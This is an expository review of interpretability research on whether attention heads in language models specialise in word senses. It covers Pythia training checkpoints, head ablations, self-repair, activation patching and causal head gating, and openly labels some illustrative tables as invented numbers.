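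Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, directly tested how attention affects the translation of pronouns. English "it", for example, becomes "er", "sie" or "es" in German depending on the gender of the noun it stands for. That noun is the clue to the right translation, just as "marinated" in "marinated lamb" is the clue that "lamb" means meat. The researchers gave two translation models, OPUS-MT and NLLB-200, sets of translations that differed only in the pronoun, and counted how often each model scored the correct one highest.

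They then changed one head at a time, setting its total attention from the pronoun to the relevant word at 0.01 or 0.99 and keeping the remaining attention in its original proportions. The table shows three heads that behaved differently.

| Head | Attends to the relevant word | Effect of changing its attention |
|---|---|---|
| Most responsive decoder head in OPUS-MT | Yes | Accuracy falls by more than 10 percentage points at 0.01 and rises by more than 5 at 0.99 |
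| Layer 12, head 4 of the NLLB-200 encoder | Yes | No clear response to either change |
| Layer 2, head 8 of the OPUS-MT encoder | No | Accuracy rises by up to 2 points at 0.99 |

In an attention map, the first two heads would look likely to resolve pronouns, but only the first had a clear effect. The third head would not stand out, though it could help if it attended to the right word. When NLLB-200 translated into French, four encoder heads behaved like the second head: they attended from the English pronoun to the noun it stood for, but none had a clear effect.

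Mąka and colleagues suggest that heads like the second one matter for other tasks. The second head might, for example, copy something about the noun other than its gender. Alternatively, other heads might do the same job. Changing heads one at a time cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that a high attention weight does not prove that a model depends on a head for a particular task.

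The same researchers extended the work to four large language models and 50 kinds of context-dependent translation in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Mąka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026). They asked separately whether a head attends to the relevant word, whether accuracy falls when it stops doing so, and whether accuracy rises when it attends more strongly. Again, a head's average attention did not reliably match its effect on performance. They attribute this mismatch to heads with overlapping functions.

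They also found "general-purpose" heads, which improved accuracy when made to attend to any of several kinds of related word. These are more like the single head that fetches either cue for "bank" than like a head dedicated to one sense. But the tasks concerned gender, formality, auxiliary verbs and inflection, so they don't show whether heads are equally general for word senses.

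## Tracking heads through training in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M

Rivière and Trott searched for heads that help with ambiguous words by following them through training. They used Pythia, a family of GPT-style models whose developers released checkpoints, which are copies saved at many points during training. At each checkpoint, they measured how well the model told word senses apart and how strongly each head attended from an ambiguous noun to its cue. A head was a candidate for helping with disambiguation if its attention to the cue grew just as the model improved. They then changed the sentences to see which heads still attended to the cue, before disabling some of the heads.

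They did this in Pythia-14M, which has 24 heads, and Pythia-410M, which has 384. They label heads by layer and number, so (3,2) is the second head in the third layer. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott points out that the numbering within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head (3,2) in another model to have the same function.

### Sentence pairs and human ratings

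Trott and Bergen (2021) wrote the sentences for an earlier study, *RAW-C*. For each of 112 ambiguous words, they wrote four short sentences, two for each of two meanings, that usually differ by only one word. For "bat", the sentence is "He saw a … bat", with "fruit" or "furry" for the animal and "wooden" or "baseball" for the club. They used two dictionaries to classify each word as a homonym or polysemous. "Lamb" is polysemous because both dictionaries list the animal and the meat under one entry, while "bat" is a homonym because both give its two meanings separate entries.

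The four sentences for a word form six pairs. Two of the pairs use the word with the same meaning, and the other four use it with different meanings. Rivière and Trott used only the 84 nouns, which gave them 504 pairs, 168 with the same meaning and 336 with different meanings.

Trott and Bergen asked 77 students to rate how related the two uses of the word were in each pair, on a five-point scale from 0 ("totally unrelated") to 4 ("same meaning"). The median rating was 4 for pairs with the same meaning, 2 for different meanings of a polysemous word and 0 for different meanings of a homonym. The students largely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.79 between each student's ratings and the mean ratings of the others.

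### The R² score

To score a model, Rivière and Trott compared these ratings with distances inside the model. They ran both sentences of a pair through it and took the vectors at the ambiguous noun in a given layer, $u$ and $v$. The cosine distance between the two vectors depends on the angle between them:

$$d=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and grows as they turn apart. Rivière and Trott then fitted a straight line that predicts the human rating from the distance, and measured how much of the variation in the ratings the line accounts for:

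$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum (y-\hat y)^2}{\sum (y-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $y$ is the human rating of a pair, $\hat y$ is the rating the line predicts and $\bar y$ is the average rating. R² is 0 when the distances don't help predict the ratings and 1 when they predict them perfectly.

The following table has invented numbers for "bat".

| Pair | Human rating | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| fruit, furry | 4 | 0.10 |
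| wooden, baseball | 4 | 0.20 |
| fruit, wooden | 0 | 0.30 |
| fruit, baseball | 0 | 0.30 |
| furry, wooden | 0 | 0.40 |
| furry, baseball | 0 | 0.20 |

The R² for these six pairs is about 0.55. The model mostly puts the two animals close together and far from the two clubs, but the furry bat is as close to the baseball bat as the wooden bat is. The real score fits a single line to all 504 pairs, so distances also have to be comparable across words.

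R² measures how much of the variation in people's relatedness ratings a model explains, not the percentage of nouns it interprets correctly. On the full set of 112 words, Trott and Bergen got an R² of 0.66 using only whether the two uses had the same meaning and whether the word was a homonym. A model could therefore separate every pair of senses and still fall well short of 1, because people also rate some different meanings as closer than others. Cosine distances from BERT and ELMo, an older language model, together gave 0.37.

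Cosine distance may also miss some of the ways a model distinguishes between uses of a word. Scott and colleagues found that the average distance between two uses of a homonym in GPT-2 Small fell from 0.215 in the middle layers to 0.167 in the late ones, while the next-word predictions decoded from the two vectors became more different. If late layers represent some sense distinctions in ways that barely change the angle between vectors, R² will understate how well the model tells those senses apart. A uniform drop in distance would not affect R², because it would only make the fitted line steeper.

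### A jump early in training

Rivière and Trott computed R² for each layer at 154 checkpoints of Pythia-14M and examined 20 checkpoints of Pythia-410M. In both models, R² rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when the model had processed two to four billion tokens. This was within the first 1.5% of training, which runs for 143,000 steps and covers about 300 billion tokens. At the end of training, R² was highest in layer 3 of 6 in Pythia-14M and in layer 24, the last, in Pythia-410M.

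They also recorded each head's attention weight from the ambiguous noun to its cue, averaged over the sentences. Two heads in the small model, (3,1) and (3,2), began attending strongly to the cue at about the time R² jumped, and the average for (3,2) reached 0.76. Head (3,1) contributed more to disambiguation early in training, and (3,2) contributed more later. Rivière and Trott call this kind of change "passing the baton".

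Pythia-410M had many more candidate heads, mostly in layers 1 to 4, well before R² peaks at layer 24. If these early heads fetch the cue, about 20 layers of heads and MLPs remain to turn it into a meaning.

Changes in the attention of certain heads accounted for up to 77% of the variance in changes in R² over training. However, most of the change in R² came in one short period, so any head that formed then would correlate strongly with it, whatever its function. It is also unclear whether attention or performance changed first, because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

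A simpler kind of head forms at about the same time. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) measured how strongly heads attend from each token to the previous one in a collection of English stories. In Pythia models from 14M to 410M, heads that attend strongly to the previous token appeared between about steps 512 and 2,000. In the RAW-C noun sentences, the cue comes directly before the noun, so these heads would also attend to the cue, and their attention to it would rise at about the time observed.

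The models were also learning about word order during this period. Rivière and Trott compared the probability that several training runs of Pythia-14M gave to a normal phrase, such as "wooden beam", with that of the reverse, "beam wooden". The preference for the normal order jumped at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, and this preference predicted R² better than the amount of training did. The jump in R² may therefore partly reflect the model learning to connect nouns with the words that modify them, whether or not the nouns are ambiguous.

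The evidence that attention causes this kind of jump is stronger for other tasks. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied tasks such as repeating a sequence of numbers in Pythia models of the same sizes. They found the first checkpoint at which a model solved a task, then made heads in the previous checkpoint use the attention patterns from the later one. Changing 16 heads this way recovered most of the improvement, but no single head was enough. Repeating a sequence, for example, required one head that attended to the previous token and another that copied.

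A similar experiment for word senses would put the attention patterns of (3,1) and (3,2) from step 2,000 into the model from step 1,000. If R² rose to near its later level, learning where to attend would explain most of the jump. If it stayed low, the model would also have had to learn how to use the cue.

### The previous-token test

Rivière and Trott designed three tests to check whether the heads were really attending to cues. The first compared a head's attention to the cue with its average attention to the immediately preceding token. Suppose a head attends from "lamb" to "marinated" with a weight of 0.8, but attends to the preceding token with an average weight of 0.5. The difference of 0.3 is the attention that its general tendency to attend to the preceding token doesn't explain. A head that always gives the preceding token a weight of 0.8 would have a difference of 0.

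Rivière and Trott calculated this difference for every sentence, head and checkpoint, and tested whether it was reliably above zero. For Pythia-14M, this meant 24 heads at 154 checkpoints, or 3,696 tests. Even if no head favoured the cue, about 185 of those tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests.

In Pythia-14M, heads (3,1) and (3,2) both passed at some checkpoints, but only (3,2) still passed at the end of training. In Pythia-410M, 11 of the 384 heads passed, including (1,11), (1,14), (6,5) and (23,8). A head can pass with a small difference if the difference is consistent.

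It also doesn't require the head to respond to ambiguity. A head could attend to the previous token more strongly from nouns than from other words, perhaps because the word before a noun often describes it. Such a head would pass whether or not the noun was ambiguous. Rivière and Trott suggest only that the heads that passed may specialise in words that modify a noun.

### Moving the cue

In the second test, Rivière and Trott inserted words between the cue and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The cue is now three words before the noun, and the word just before the noun is "of", which fits both meanings.

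The two heads in the small model behaved differently in this test. Head (3,1) still attended to "friendly", and its attention developed over training much as it had with the original sentences. Head (3,2) attended mainly to "of". Together with the first test, this suggests that (3,2) attends to whatever comes directly before a noun, and that it attended to the cue in the original sentences because the cue was in that position.

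Head (3,2) may still get information about the cue indirectly. By the third layer, heads in the first two layers may already have added information about "friendly" to the vector at "of", where (3,2) could pick it up. An attention map cannot show whether this happens.

Several heads in layers 1, 2 and 4 of Pythia-14M had mostly ignored the cue when it came directly before the noun, but unexpectedly attended strongly to the last inserted word. That word was usually a common preposition such as "of", so Rivière and Trott suggest that these heads may respond to word frequency.

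In Pythia-410M, several heads still attended to the cue after it moved, including (1,7) and (1,14) in the first layer and (6,4) and (24,8) in later layers. For many of these heads, attention developed over training much as it had with the original sentences.

### Changing the cue's part of speech

In the original sentences, the cue is an adjective or another word that modifies the noun. The third test used verbs, as in "He swung the bat", and nouns in other positions, as in "The pond was drained".

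In Pythia-14M, almost completely different sets of heads attended to the two kinds of cue. Most of these heads were in layer 6, the last layer, and neither set overlapped much with the heads that attended to the original cues. A possible exception was head (3,1), which attended to noun cues at about step 1,000.

In Pythia-14M, largely different heads attended to the verbs and to the modifiers that indicate a noun's sense. This is the clearest division of labour among heads in the study, but it doesn't follow word senses. "Swung" indicates that a bat is a club, and "marinated" indicates that lamb is meat. If heads specialised by sense, the head for clubs should attend to both "swung" in "He swung the bat" and "wooden" in "He saw a wooden bat".

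It's less certain that the division depends on the cue. The ambiguous word is a verb in "The pond was drained" but a noun in "He swung the bat", so its part of speech changes along with the cue's, and the heads may be responding to either. To tell which, a researcher would need sentences with noun cues for ambiguous nouns, such as "The chef served the lamb" and "The shepherd fed the lamb".

In Pythia-410M, some heads, including (1,7), (1,14), (4,7) and (6,10), attended to both verb and noun cues. Most of these heads somewhat preferred one kind of cue, often nouns, but they attended even to the less preferred kind more than other heads did. The model also had heads that strongly preferred one kind, with (6,5) and (23,11) attending mainly to nouns and (4,4) and (11,2) mainly to verbs.

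The table compares the two heads from Pythia-14M with the one head in Pythia-410M that Rivière and Trott say passed all three tests.

| Head | Attends to the cue more than to previous tokens in general | Attends to the cue in "friendly sort of lamb" | Attends to verb and noun cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M (3,1) | At some checkpoints, but not at the end | Yes | Possibly to nouns, around step 1,000 |
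| 14M (3,2) | Yes | No, mainly to "of" | No |
| 410M (1,14) | Yes | Yes | Yes, both |

### The disambiguation index

With 384 heads in the larger model, Rivière and Trott needed a way to combine the results. Their disambiguation index is the average of five measures for each head:

- how closely changes in its attention to the cue followed changes in R² during training
- its average attention to noun cues at the end of training
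- its average attention to verb cues at the end of training
- the result of the test against previous tokens in general, as a *t*-statistic
- its average attention to the cue in "sort of" sentences at the end of training

These measures have different units, so Rivière and Trott first converted each one to a *z*-score by subtracting the mean over all heads and dividing by the standard deviation. An index of 2 therefore means a head scored, on average, two standard deviations above the mean.

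Most heads had low scores and only a few had very high ones. The six highest were (1,3), (1,13), (1,14), (2,3), (4,7) and (6,10). Five of them are in the first four layers, as were most of the original candidates.

The index cannot find sense-dedicated heads, because a head must attend to many kinds of cue to score highly. If a tenth of the cues were about food, a head that gave those cues a weight of 0.9 and all others 0 would have an average attention of 0.09. It would rank below a head that gave every cue a weight of 0.2. The high-scoring heads are general partly because Rivière and Trott ranked heads by generality. The finding that only the larger model had heads this general is more informative.

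### What the larger model adds

Rivière and Trott suggest that a larger model has more capacity for abstract functions. In the small model, separate heads may perform simpler functions that together help with disambiguation, such as attending to the word before a noun. In the larger model, a single head may attend to the disambiguating cue wherever it occurs and whatever its part of speech. If so, the best heads are more general in the larger model, which is the opposite of what we would expect if larger models increasingly gave each sense its own head.

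But the larger model also has 16 times as many heads, so it would be more likely to contain a few very general ones even if the typical head were no different. Its noun-preferring and verb-preferring heads show that the larger model did not simply replace specialised heads with general ones. The stress tests cover only two models, so it is hard to say whether generality grows steadily with size.

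Because (1,14) is in the first layer, it reads the stream before any other component has added to it, so the vector at "lamb" is the same for the meat and the animal. Its attention can depend only on which words are in the sentence and where they are. It could attend more to particular cue words, such as food words, but it cannot first determine the sense of "lamb" and then attend accordingly. Heads in later layers, such as (4,7) and (6,10), don't have this limit.

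A simpler rule might also explain how (1,14) passed all three tests. The test sentences are short, and the cue is often the most informative word near the ambiguous one. In "He swung the bat" and "The pond was drained", only "the" and "was" separate the cue from the ambiguous word. A head that skipped common words and attended to the nearest informative one would therefore attend to the cue in both sentences. It would probably do the same in "friendly sort of lamb", if "sort" is common enough to skip.

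A better test would add an informative word that fits both meanings, as in "the marinated, expensive lamb". A head that selects the nearest informative word should attend to "expensive", while one that selects the disambiguating cue should attend to "marinated".

### A follow-up with 24 models

More attention to the cue does not always go with better disambiguation. In *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, Trott and Rivière (2026) calculated the same R² score for 24 models in the BERT family, using RAW-C for English and a similar dataset of 812 sentence pairs for Spanish. In the Spanish sentences, the cue comes after the ambiguous word, so they needed models that use context from both directions.

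For each layer, they took the strongest attention from the ambiguous word to its cue by any head up to that layer. R² was lower in layers where this attention was stronger, after they accounted for model size, layer depth, how spread out the layer's vectors were and how many tokens the word was split into. They had expected it to be higher.

Trott and Rivière offer two explanations. Disambiguation may work better when it is spread across several heads, or the strongest attention from any one head may be a poor measure of it. They also warn that the analysis is only correlational.

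The result may be consistent with the training histories of the Pythia models. Before step 1,000, the heads in Pythia-14M barely attended to the cue, so the rise shows the difference between a model with almost none of this attention and one with it. By contrast, the BERT models had all finished training. Disambiguation may require some attention to the cue but not benefit from more. Still, the follow-up weakens the case for ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the cue, as three of the five parts of the disambiguation index do.

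### Missing comparisons

Rivière and Trott point out several gaps in their study. For example, they did not test the same heads on unambiguous words, as in "marinated pork", so the heads may respond to ambiguity or may help interpret any noun in context.

They also leave the value matrices, which are part of the OV circuit, to future work, so their tests cover where a head attends but not what it writes. They also could not check whether the heads that attended to verb or noun cues improved R², because nobody had collected human ratings for the modified sentences.

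The study did not compare a head's attention across senses, which is its most important limitation for deciding whether senses have their own heads. The scores combine "marinated lamb" with "friendly lamb", and "fruit bat" with "baseball bat". RAW-C has two sentences for each sense of each noun, so the comparison would be easy. A researcher could average the attention for each sense separately, or group the nouns to compare classes such as foods and animals.

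The average of 0.76 for (3,2) does rule out some kinds of selectivity. An attention weight cannot be higher than 1, so if the cues for a class of senses make up a share *p* of the sentences, their average weight must be at least

$$1-\frac{1-0.76}{p}$$

If (3,2) preferred one sense of every noun, the less preferred senses would make up half of the sentences and still have an average weight of at least 0.52. The head therefore attends to cues for both senses of many nouns. However, for a class that makes up less than 24% of the sentences, the formula gives a negative lower bound, which rules nothing out. For example, (3,2) could give no weight to any cue for a food sense and still average 0.76 if those cues appeared in less than 24% of the sentences.

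## Removing heads and swapping activations

Attention weights show where a head attends but not whether the model depends on it, so Rivière and Trott disabled the heads they had found in both Pythia models and recorded how far R² fell. R² here measures how well the distances between a noun's vectors match people's ratings of relatedness.

### Disabling heads in the two Pythia models

They left each head in place and changed only its query and key matrices, which determine where it attends. In one version, they set both matrices to zero. The head's scores then no longer depend on the words, and softmax spreads its attention roughly evenly. In "She liked the marinated lamb", a head that had given "marinated" a weight of 0.76 would give it about 0.2. The head would still pass on a little information about "marinated" because its OV circuit would be intact. In the other version, they reset the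 matrices to their values after the first training step, before the head had learned anything useful.

Disabling any head may do some harm, so the researchers also disabled control heads in the same layers. In Pythia-14M, they compared heads (3,1) and (3,2), alone and together, with (3,3) and (3,4). In Pythia-410M, they took the six heads with the highest disambiguation index and paired each with a lower-scoring head from the same layer. The table shows how much more R² fell when they disabled the target heads than when they disabled the controls, averaged over training.

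| Change to the head | 14M, best layer | 410M, average of all layers | 410M, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices set to zero | 0.03 | 0.001 | No clear difference |
| Matrices reset to step 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 | No clear difference |

The small model lost a large share of its R² because that R² was only 0.15 at the end of training. Compared with the controls, disabling the target heads lowered its R² by a further 21% when the matrices were set to zero and 33% when they were reset. In Pythia-410M, which reached an R² of 0.524, the further reduction was less than 1%.

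These ablations are also the evidence for "passing the baton". Disabling (3,1) did more damage early in training and disabling (3,2) did more later, as if (3,2) had taken over supplying information that (3,1) used to supply. Disabling both lowered R² more consistently throughout training. A researcher who tested only the finished model could easily have missed that (3,1) mattered earlier.

The role also passed to the head that had failed the test in which the cue was moved, since attending to the word directly before the noun is enough for the original sentences. The clearest causal result for the finished small model is therefore about a head that probably follows word order rather than meaning.

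The fall in R² also doesn't show which senses a head serves. Disabling a head that fetched only the cues for food senses would lower R², because "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb" would become harder to tell apart. But R² would also fall if the disabled head fetched every kind of cue.

### Why the loss is so small in Pythia-410M

Rivière and Trott report an effect about 30 times as large in Pythia-14M as in Pythia-410M. Part of this gap comes from the choice of checkpoints. Before step 1,000, the models hardly separate senses, so there is little separation to lose. These early checkpoints make up about 7% of those used for Pythia-14M but about half of those used for Pythia-410M, which lowers the larger model's average. Leaving them out would probably reduce the ratio to about 15.

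The two models also differ in how far the disabled heads are from the layer where R² is highest. In Pythia-14M, the heads and the highest R² are both in layer 3. In Pythia-410M, the heads are in layers 1 to 6 and R² is highest in layer 24, so at least 18 layers could make up for the loss. The damage was most visible in the first twelve layers, and by the end of training it was no greater in the last layers than the damage from disabling control heads. Some heads in layers 22 to 24 also attend to the cue and could retrieve its information again.

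But recovery by later layers cannot fully explain the small loss. Even if the entire loss occurred after step 1,000 and within the first twelve layers, R² would have dropped by only about 0.004 there, so something else must have kept the loss small from the start.

Rivière and Trott suggest that the functions of the 384 heads overlap, so when one stops attending to the cue, others still do. This idea has a long history. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which researchers removed many heads, sometimes most of them, with little loss of performance. One is *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig, 2019). Most of these studies used BERT or small transformers trained for the purpose.

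Nam and colleagues found similar overlap in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They searched ten times, from different starting points, for heads that helped with a set of syntax problems. About 70% of heads helped in at least one search, but no more than 1.5% helped in all ten. Many different combinations of heads therefore worked well enough, and few heads were indispensable.

The six heads may also have been the wrong ones to disable. Rivière and Trott chose heads that attended to cues in many positions and parts of speech, but measured R² only on sentences with the cue directly before the noun. They acknowledge that the most versatile heads need not be the ones most involved in those sentences. In the small model, head (3,2) failed the test with a moved cue but mattered most late in training. A similar head in Pythia-410M could contribute heavily to disambiguation and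 still have a low disambiguation index.

Finally, the disabled heads may have kept working in part, because their OV circuits were still active and an attention weight of 0.2 on "marinated" still carries some information. MLPs cannot move information from one position to another, but they could turn a weak signal into a clear distinction, and the larger model has many more of them.

These explanations predict different results. If the heads compensate for one another, disabling all six together should do much more damage than the sum of the six separate losses. If the wrong heads were chosen, disabling each of the 384 heads in turn should reveal some that matter more. Setting a head's whole output to zero would show how much its OV circuit had still contributed. With only 504 sentence pairs, these tests would not take much computing.

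### How models make up for missing heads

In self-repair, other components change their behaviour after an ablation and offset some of the damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that in several models, including Pythia-1B, other components partly compensated for the removal of many individual heads in the later layers. This is only indirect evidence about the Pythia-410M heads, which are in early layers.

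In the best-studied case, a sentence mentions Mary and John, then says that John gave something to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads in GPT-2 Small copy the right name to the output. The model normally prefers "Mary" to "John" by 2.57 logits (the scores that softmax turns into probabilities). *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

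A backup head may have no measurable effect until the main heads are removed, so removing it from the intact model will not reveal it. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of removing each head from the intact model and again after removing the main heads, then rank heads by how much the effect grows. In the name task, a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The same procedure could show whether other heads become important when the six heads in Pythia-410M are disabled.

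Some apparent repair does not require any head to take over. GPT-2 Small also has heads that suppress the name the model is about to produce. When the copying heads are removed, the model predicts that name less strongly, so these heads suppress it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to two such heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that the suppression is already present in the intact model and does not arise in response to the damage.

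Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured these contributions in six Pythia models on the name task, using the identity

$$H=D-R-B-N$$

Here *D* is the direct contribution to the correct answer lost by removing the heads, and *H* is the harm that reaches the output. *R* is the amount by which weaker opposition reduces that harm, *B* is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and *N* corrects for the rescaling the model applies before its output.

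When the loss *D* was 0.5 logits in each model, the rest of the network in Pythia-410M compensated by about 0.55 logits, so the model ended slightly more confident in the right name than before. In Pythia-12B, the rest of the network compensated by only about 0.12 logits, leaving a net loss of 0.38. Weaker opposition alone offset almost three quarters of the loss in the smaller model but only about a tenth in the larger one.

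If the same is true of word senses, removing heads would be a poor way to find the important ones in Pythia-410M. Comparing models of different sizes would also be harder. Removing a head might do more harm in Pythia-12B than in Pythia-410M, even if the two heads were equally specialised, because the larger model repairs less of the damage. A study of whether specialisation grows with size would have to measure each head's contribution as well as the harm from removing it.

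But the name task may be a poor guide here. Gupta and colleagues measured a preference between two output words, and the heads they studied write almost directly to that output, whereas R² depends on the vector at the noun, which many later layers change. They also tested no model smaller than Pythia-410M, so their results don't show how well Pythia-14M repairs itself.

### Swapping activations between sentences

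Scott and colleagues studied the path from an ambiguous word to the model's prediction at the level of whole layers. They used GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters, 12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers), which come from different developers. They tested homonyms, such as "bank", and words with a newer technical or slang sense, such as "mouse". Results were similar for both groups, and the figures below are for homonyms.

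They first used the logit lens, which applies a model's final readout to the vector at an earlier layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. At each layer, they compared the two vectors for a word by cosine distance, and the two resulting predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

$P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the probabilities of word *i* in the two sentences. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical. If the model gave "loan" 0.9 and "mud" 0.1 in one sentence and the reverse in the other, the divergence would be about 1.76.

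In all three models, the two vectors for a word were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together, but the predictions kept diverging. In GPT-2 Small, the average divergence rose from 2.08 in the early layers to 10.70 in the middle layers and 16.45 in the late layers. In the other two models, some late values were too extreme to average, but their ranks rose in the same way.

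Scott and colleagues tested whether these vectors affect the output by using activation patching on pairs such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". At one layer, they copied the whole vector at "bank" from one sentence into the other and let the model continue. They counted how many of its ten most likely next words matched those from the sentence that supplied the vector. The table gives the average or median distances, and the range of matches for swaps in the two directions.

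| Model and measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, distance | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 Small, share matching | 0.34 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, share matching | 0.28–0.34 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, share matching | 0.23–0.24 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.95 |

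The late vectors therefore still carry the difference between the sentences, even though they are closer together than the middle ones. But the figures for late layers are high partly because of how the swap test works. After a swap at the last layer, only a fixed readout lies between the new vector and the prediction at that word, so the new vector determines the prediction.

The figures for the early layers may reflect no effect at all, because the researchers kept only pairs whose top predictions overlapped by less than 0.4 before any swap. The lack of effect would make sense if the model is still gathering context in those layers, since later heads can attend to "local" again and pull the vector back towards the lender sense.

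The middle layers are the most informative. By then, the vector at "bank" already determines most but not all of the prediction, so heads and MLPs across many layers seem to contribute. This fits the idea that a model can lose a single early head and still distinguish the word's senses.

In a third experiment, Scott and colleagues set the residual stream to zero at one layer and measured what happened in later layers. They always left the first two to four layers untouched. The models responded very differently:

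- In GPT-2 Small, zeroing a layer in the first half removed nearly all the distance between the two vectors, while zeroing a late layer removed about 10%.
- In Qwen2.5-32B, the loss was nearly complete up to about layer 30 and about 5% in the late layers.
- In Llama-3.2-3B, the vectors lost no more than about 14% of their distance wherever the damage was, but the difference between the predictions fell by 95% or more.

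The researchers found no clear architectural reason for this, since Llama and Qwen share several design features that GPT-2 lacks. The models evidently don't all depend on the same part of the network. Zeroing the stream is also a very blunt intervention, because it deletes everything earlier layers have written, including the word's identity.

The choice of sentences limits what all three experiments can show. Scott and colleagues kept a pair of sentences only if the model's predictions for the two differed by a KL divergence of more than 0.5, or more than 1 for the swaps. This guaranteed some divergence at the end, and the results don't cover words whose senses a model fails to separate.

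Some of the logit lens sentences put the cue after the ambiguous word. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the vector at "bank" cannot reflect "river", because these models process text only from left to right. Other pairs use a word as both a noun and a verb, such as "read my book" and "book a flight", so differences in grammar could account for part of the distance.

As a control, the researchers measured distances in Llama-3.2-3B for words in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The median distance in the middle layers was 0.22, compared with 0.55 for homonyms, so word order alone does not explain the result. But the reordered sentences contain the same words, while the words around the homonym differ within each homonym pair. A better control would compare two different sentences in which "bank" means a lender, like the same-meaning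 pairs in RAW-C.

### What a test for sense-dedicated heads would need

None of these experiments removed an individual head and then measured the effect on each of a word's two senses separately. A test for sense-dedicated heads needs what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, in which removing one head harms only one sense and removing another head harms only the other.

Both halves are necessary because, as with the default sense of "bank", one sense may simply be more fragile than the other.

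R² cannot show a double dissociation, because it gives a single score for all the pairs. A researcher would need a separate score for each sense, such as how strongly the model prefers "meat" to "animal" when asked what kind of thing the lamb is. Researchers have measured each sense separately after removing neurons, and could do the same for heads.

Researchers could use causal head gating to search for suitable heads in larger models. Nam and colleagues multiply the output of each head by a gate between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the head unchanged and 0 removes it. They keep the model's weights fixed and train only the gates, so that the model predicts the text in a chosen dataset as well as possible. They do this twice, once with the gates pushed slightly towards 1 and once towards 0. If a gate stays near 1 both times, its head helps with the task. If it stays near 0 both times, the head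 interferes, and if it moves whichever way it is pushed, the head makes no difference.

A second version of the method compares two datasets. Leaving out the push on the gates, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(G)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(G)$$

where *G* is the set of gates and each $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the model predicts one dataset. The result is a set of gates that damages one ability while sparing the other.

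Nam and colleagues applied this to six simple word tasks in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each prompt gave the model either ten examples or a written instruction with one example. They trained the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth, to guard against gates that only fit particular prompts. When they disrupted the model's ability to follow instructions, its accuracy at forming plurals fell from 98% to 0% with instructions but only to 92% with examples. When they instead disrupted its ability to learn from examples, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% with examples, but also fell to 21% with instructions.

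The separation was therefore clean in only one direction for plurals. It held in both directions for two of the six tasks, translating English into French and putting verbs into the past tense. This is close to a double dissociation, though between sets of heads rather than individual heads.

A researcher could train the gates to make a model forget the food senses of "lamb" and "chicken" but keep the animal senses, and then do the reverse. The gates should have the same effects on a word left out of training, such as "rabbit". If closing two or three gates was enough, that would support the idea that some heads are dedicated to particular senses. If the method had to adjust hundreds of gates slightly, the senses would be separable only in the combined output of many heads.

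Another approach is to score heads by what they write. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, introduced a method called LOCOS for this purpose. In the notation used earlier for attention, the contribution of a head at position *i*, reading from position *j*, to the logit of word *y* is

$$\phi_{ij}=a_{ij}\,x_j\,W_{OV}\,u_y$$

where $u_y$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of *y*. The method adds up these contributions from the relevant passage and subtracts the average contribution from an equally long stretch of other text. In one illustration, a head gives the relevant words a weight of 0.30 but contributes almost nothing to the answer, while another gives them only 0.08 and contributes 1.3.

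A researcher could adapt this to "lamb" by replacing $u_y$ with the direction for "meat" minus the direction for "animal". These invented scores show what different heads would look like.

| Head | Reading "marinated" | Reading "friendly" |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both senses | +2 | −2 |
| Dedicated to meat | +2 | 0 |
| Dedicated to the animal | 0 | −2 |

Gema and colleagues tested their method on six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using questions that require a model to understand a sentence hidden in a long text instead of copying from it. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 heads ranked highest by their method cut the score on these questions from 0.401 to 0. Disabling the 50 heads chosen by the best existing method, which relied on attention, cut it to 0.292.

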